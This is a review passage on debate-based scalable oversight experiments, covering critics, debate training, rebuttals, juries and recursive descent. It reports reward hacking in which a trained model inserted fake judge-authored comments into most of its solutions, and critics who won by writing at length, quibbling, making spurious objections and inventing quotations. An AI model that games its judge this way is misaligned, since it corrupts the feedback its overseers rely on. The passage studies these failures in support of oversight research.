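### Critics that a judge can use

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal examined when debate helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. One AI, the proposer, writes an answer and argues for it. A critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge marks the answer right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues alone. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids.

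The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic (%) | Judge checked, with critic (%) |
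|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Grids | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67 | 53 |

In the first three pairings, the judge's approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected right answers about as often as before. Approving fewer wrong answers is the more useful improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning. A second proposer-like advocate did not produce the same gain on the coding tasks, so the benefit did not come simply from using more compute.

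In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statement as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge often just summarised what each side had said. Because these two less capable pairings fell short in both respects, the five pairings cannot show which matters more.

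With the critic's help, the successful judges scored within three points of the critic. A judge that copied the critic would have done about as well. The critics could agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained them to win, so the experiment mainly shows that a weak judge can make good use of a competent and reasonably honest adviser.

Even when a debater finds the right point, the judge may fail to use it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examines 12 debates on logic puzzles that its strongest judge decided wrongly. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. In the hidden-story debates of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by contrast, most of the human judges' mistakes were due to the honest debater, who had usually chosen poor quotations.

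### Training debaters to win

Developers often train a model by rewarding it when an AI judge approves of its answers. The model can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

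They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. It wrote a solution as Alice and a short critique as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder. The comparison runs left out Bob.

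When trained alone, Alice learned to cheat, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began inserting comments written as though they came from the judge, and by 30 percent of the way through training, these appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers about as well late in training as they had earlier. Alice's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without Bob and 77.3 percent when the researchers used the answer key to reward her. Bob recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by relying on the weak judge. That gain is modest, and the judge's consistency matters more, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

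This result required a limit on how much Bob could write. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left Bob little room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, he learned to quibble over the wording of problems, whether or not his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions.

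Wells and others (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy rose in that experiment, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Wells and others used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and did not need this limit. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference made the judge more or less robust.

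Another DeepMind test bears on whether a judge can settle a disputed point. The researchers gave Bob fixed solutions and used the answer key to train him in two ways. He became accurate when they rewarded him for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy for him to learn from.

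The judge's task also made some of Bob's best objections less useful. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a faulty step does not prove the answer wrong. Even after Bob exposed a real mistake, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself. Common-law judges would have called such an issue immaterial, since settling it did not decide the case.

Splitting up the solution without a critic did not help either. When the researchers asked Alice to write in numbered steps for the judge alone, her accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly. They guess that the formatting distracted her from the mathematics.

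### Whether further rounds help

In the three successful pairings that Elasky and colleagues studied, rebuttals rarely changed the judges' decisions. Judges who read only the opening statements agreed with judges who read the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Similarly, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that explicit refutation did not yet seem to play a role in the judge's decisions.

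Kenton and colleagues also saw no advantage in a rebuttal with their ordinary judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With the weakened judge, a rebuttal from Alice did help, and it brought her accuracy nearly back to what it had been with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal.

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got different results for different tasks. Their 2026 post describes a way to imitate training without changing a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each side submitted whichever of several attempts the judge scored best.

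The experiments used 28 questions in all. On programming problems, choosing the answers the judge liked best raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on grid puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measured different things. Elasky and colleagues measured whether the judge labelled existing answers correctly. The other two teams measured the accuracy of the answers produced by optimising against the judge. Suppose the judge gives a wrong answer a 60 percent chance of being right and a correct answer 55 percent, and a rebuttal changes these to 57 and 58 percent. The judge still labels both answers correct, so its labels are no better,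 but a procedure that picks the answer with the higher score now picks the correct one.

The judges also differed in how much they could reason. Arcadia Alignment's judge gave its verdict in a single token without reasoning first, much like DeepMind's weakened judge, whereas the successful judges in the Elasky study usually checked answers themselves. A rebuttal may therefore help most when the judge can do little checking itself. With DeepMind's weakened judge, Bob also relied heavily on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from Alice's solution. The extra round may have helped partly by letting her answer accusations that a better judge would have rejected. This explanation is tentative because no experiment here varied the judge's reasoning and the measure of success together.

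The studies also seem to disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that selecting stronger critiques made little difference once there was a critic. In the preliminary DeepMind runs, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than having no critic. Choosing among a few dozen answers puts far less pressure on a critic than a long training run, during which Alice can learn to beat an opponent who never changes. Arcadia suggests that its optimisation may have been too weak to reveal the benefit.

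Its critics also had no private space for reasoning. They sometimes listed several supposed flaws, realised they were mistaken, and only then found a real one. By then the judge had good reason to doubt them.

### Human judges and juries of models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested 507 human judgments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which each side had three turns of at most 100 words, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

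In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. Under consultancy it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate figures fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. But accuracy would also be expected to rise from 41 to 50 percent if people learned nothing and guessed again at random. Coin tosses would give at least 53 correct answers out of 92 about 9 percent of the time, so this experiment alone does not firmly show that people finished above chance.

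A second group gives better support for a real effect. Its members read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent. The gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, but accuracy started near 50 percent, so guessing again cannot explain the rise. Together, the two groups suggest that debate helps people modestly on unfamiliar factual questions, but more than a third of their final answers were wrong, so they were far less reliable than the theorems assume.

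The results for AI judges varied much more. The table gives their accuracy when the researchers did not tell them to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | No |
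| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, which left debate little room to help. The comparison with people is therefore less damning than the paper's title suggests. Gemma-3-4B's fall is more worrying, because this weak judge was right nearly three quarters of the time at the start but only at chance after the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate, though they did not vary the gap directly.

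Adding more judges reduces error only if they make different mistakes. If seven judges each err 10 percent of the time independently, their majority is wrong about 0.3 percent of the time. If they all err on the same 10 percent of cases, the majority is still wrong 10 percent of the time, and a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards those cases. In a theoretical paper that Carro and colleagues discuss, Voudouris and others (2026) argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

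Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven AI judges, giving some judges a true general belief and others a false one. Larger panels did not have significantly higher final accuracy. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8 percent of the time and a wrong answer only 17.7 percent of the time. Discussion did raise accuracy in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The judges on those panels also had varied invented backgrounds, so the gain might have come from either kind of diversity.

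Human judges did better with simple voting than with discussion. Their group decisions were correct 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it, or 65.3 percent when more confident members' votes counted for more. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve individual accuracy.

### How close the experiments come to descent

None of these protocols makes debaters move repeatedly from a claim to a smaller one until the judge has only one step left.

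| Experiments | What the judge decides | Closest approach to a single checkable point |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-story debates, 2023–2024 | Which answer about the story is right | A quotation from the story |
| Elasky and colleagues | Whether a program or grid is right | A test input or grid that shows a mistake |
| Kenton and colleagues | Whether a final answer is right | A step that Bob attacks, which may not settle the answer |
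| Arcadia Alignment | Whether a program, grid or proof is right | A flaw that the critic names |
| Carro and colleagues | Which of two statements is true | None required by the rules |

The programming tasks come nearest to narrowing a dispute to one checkable point. If the critic names an input on which the program gives the wrong output, the judge can check that case and reject the program without reading the rest. This narrows the dispute in one step, but the critic has to find the error unaided. A round of descent is meant to leave the judge with less to decide, whereas a rebuttal gives the judge more to read about the same answer, so the lack of benefit from rebuttals is also weak evidence about descent.

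*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Anthropic, 2023) describes debates in which researchers deliberately avoided narrowing the dispute and had the judge evaluate the entire argument rather than focus on a single crux. They expected this to be less brittle, but accepted that some questions would take enormous resources to resolve or be impossible to resolve. The 2020 physics debates did move from one claim to another, but the debaters were human.

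In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested descent over several levels with AI debaters. They trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long stories. A much stronger model, GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the last subclaim. The researchers trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and updated it five times as often as the prover, following the advice in the theory.

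The training did not produce truthful or robust reasoning. Guan and Hou report that the models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and argue that the models' small size does not fully explain the result.

That explanation may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. A model with a billion parameters may be unable to divide a question about a long story into sensible subclaims, whatever its incentives. The theory also requires stable arguments, which Guan and Hou tried to reflect by checking each final subclaim several times and taking a majority vote. Repeated checks make the judge's verdict on a subclaim more reliable, but the conclusion still depends on that subclaim just as much. Because the judge was far more capable than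 the debaters, the experiment also could not show whether a weak judge can handle the last step.

Older evidence on that question is discouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A step can be harder to judge out of context, as with the ambiguous "iceberg" in the physics debates.

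There appears to be no published experiment in which capable AI debaters narrow a dispute over several levels and a weaker judge decides only the final step. Arcadia Alignment says it is particularly interested in testing protocols that reward debaters for recursively splitting a problem into simpler subclaims.
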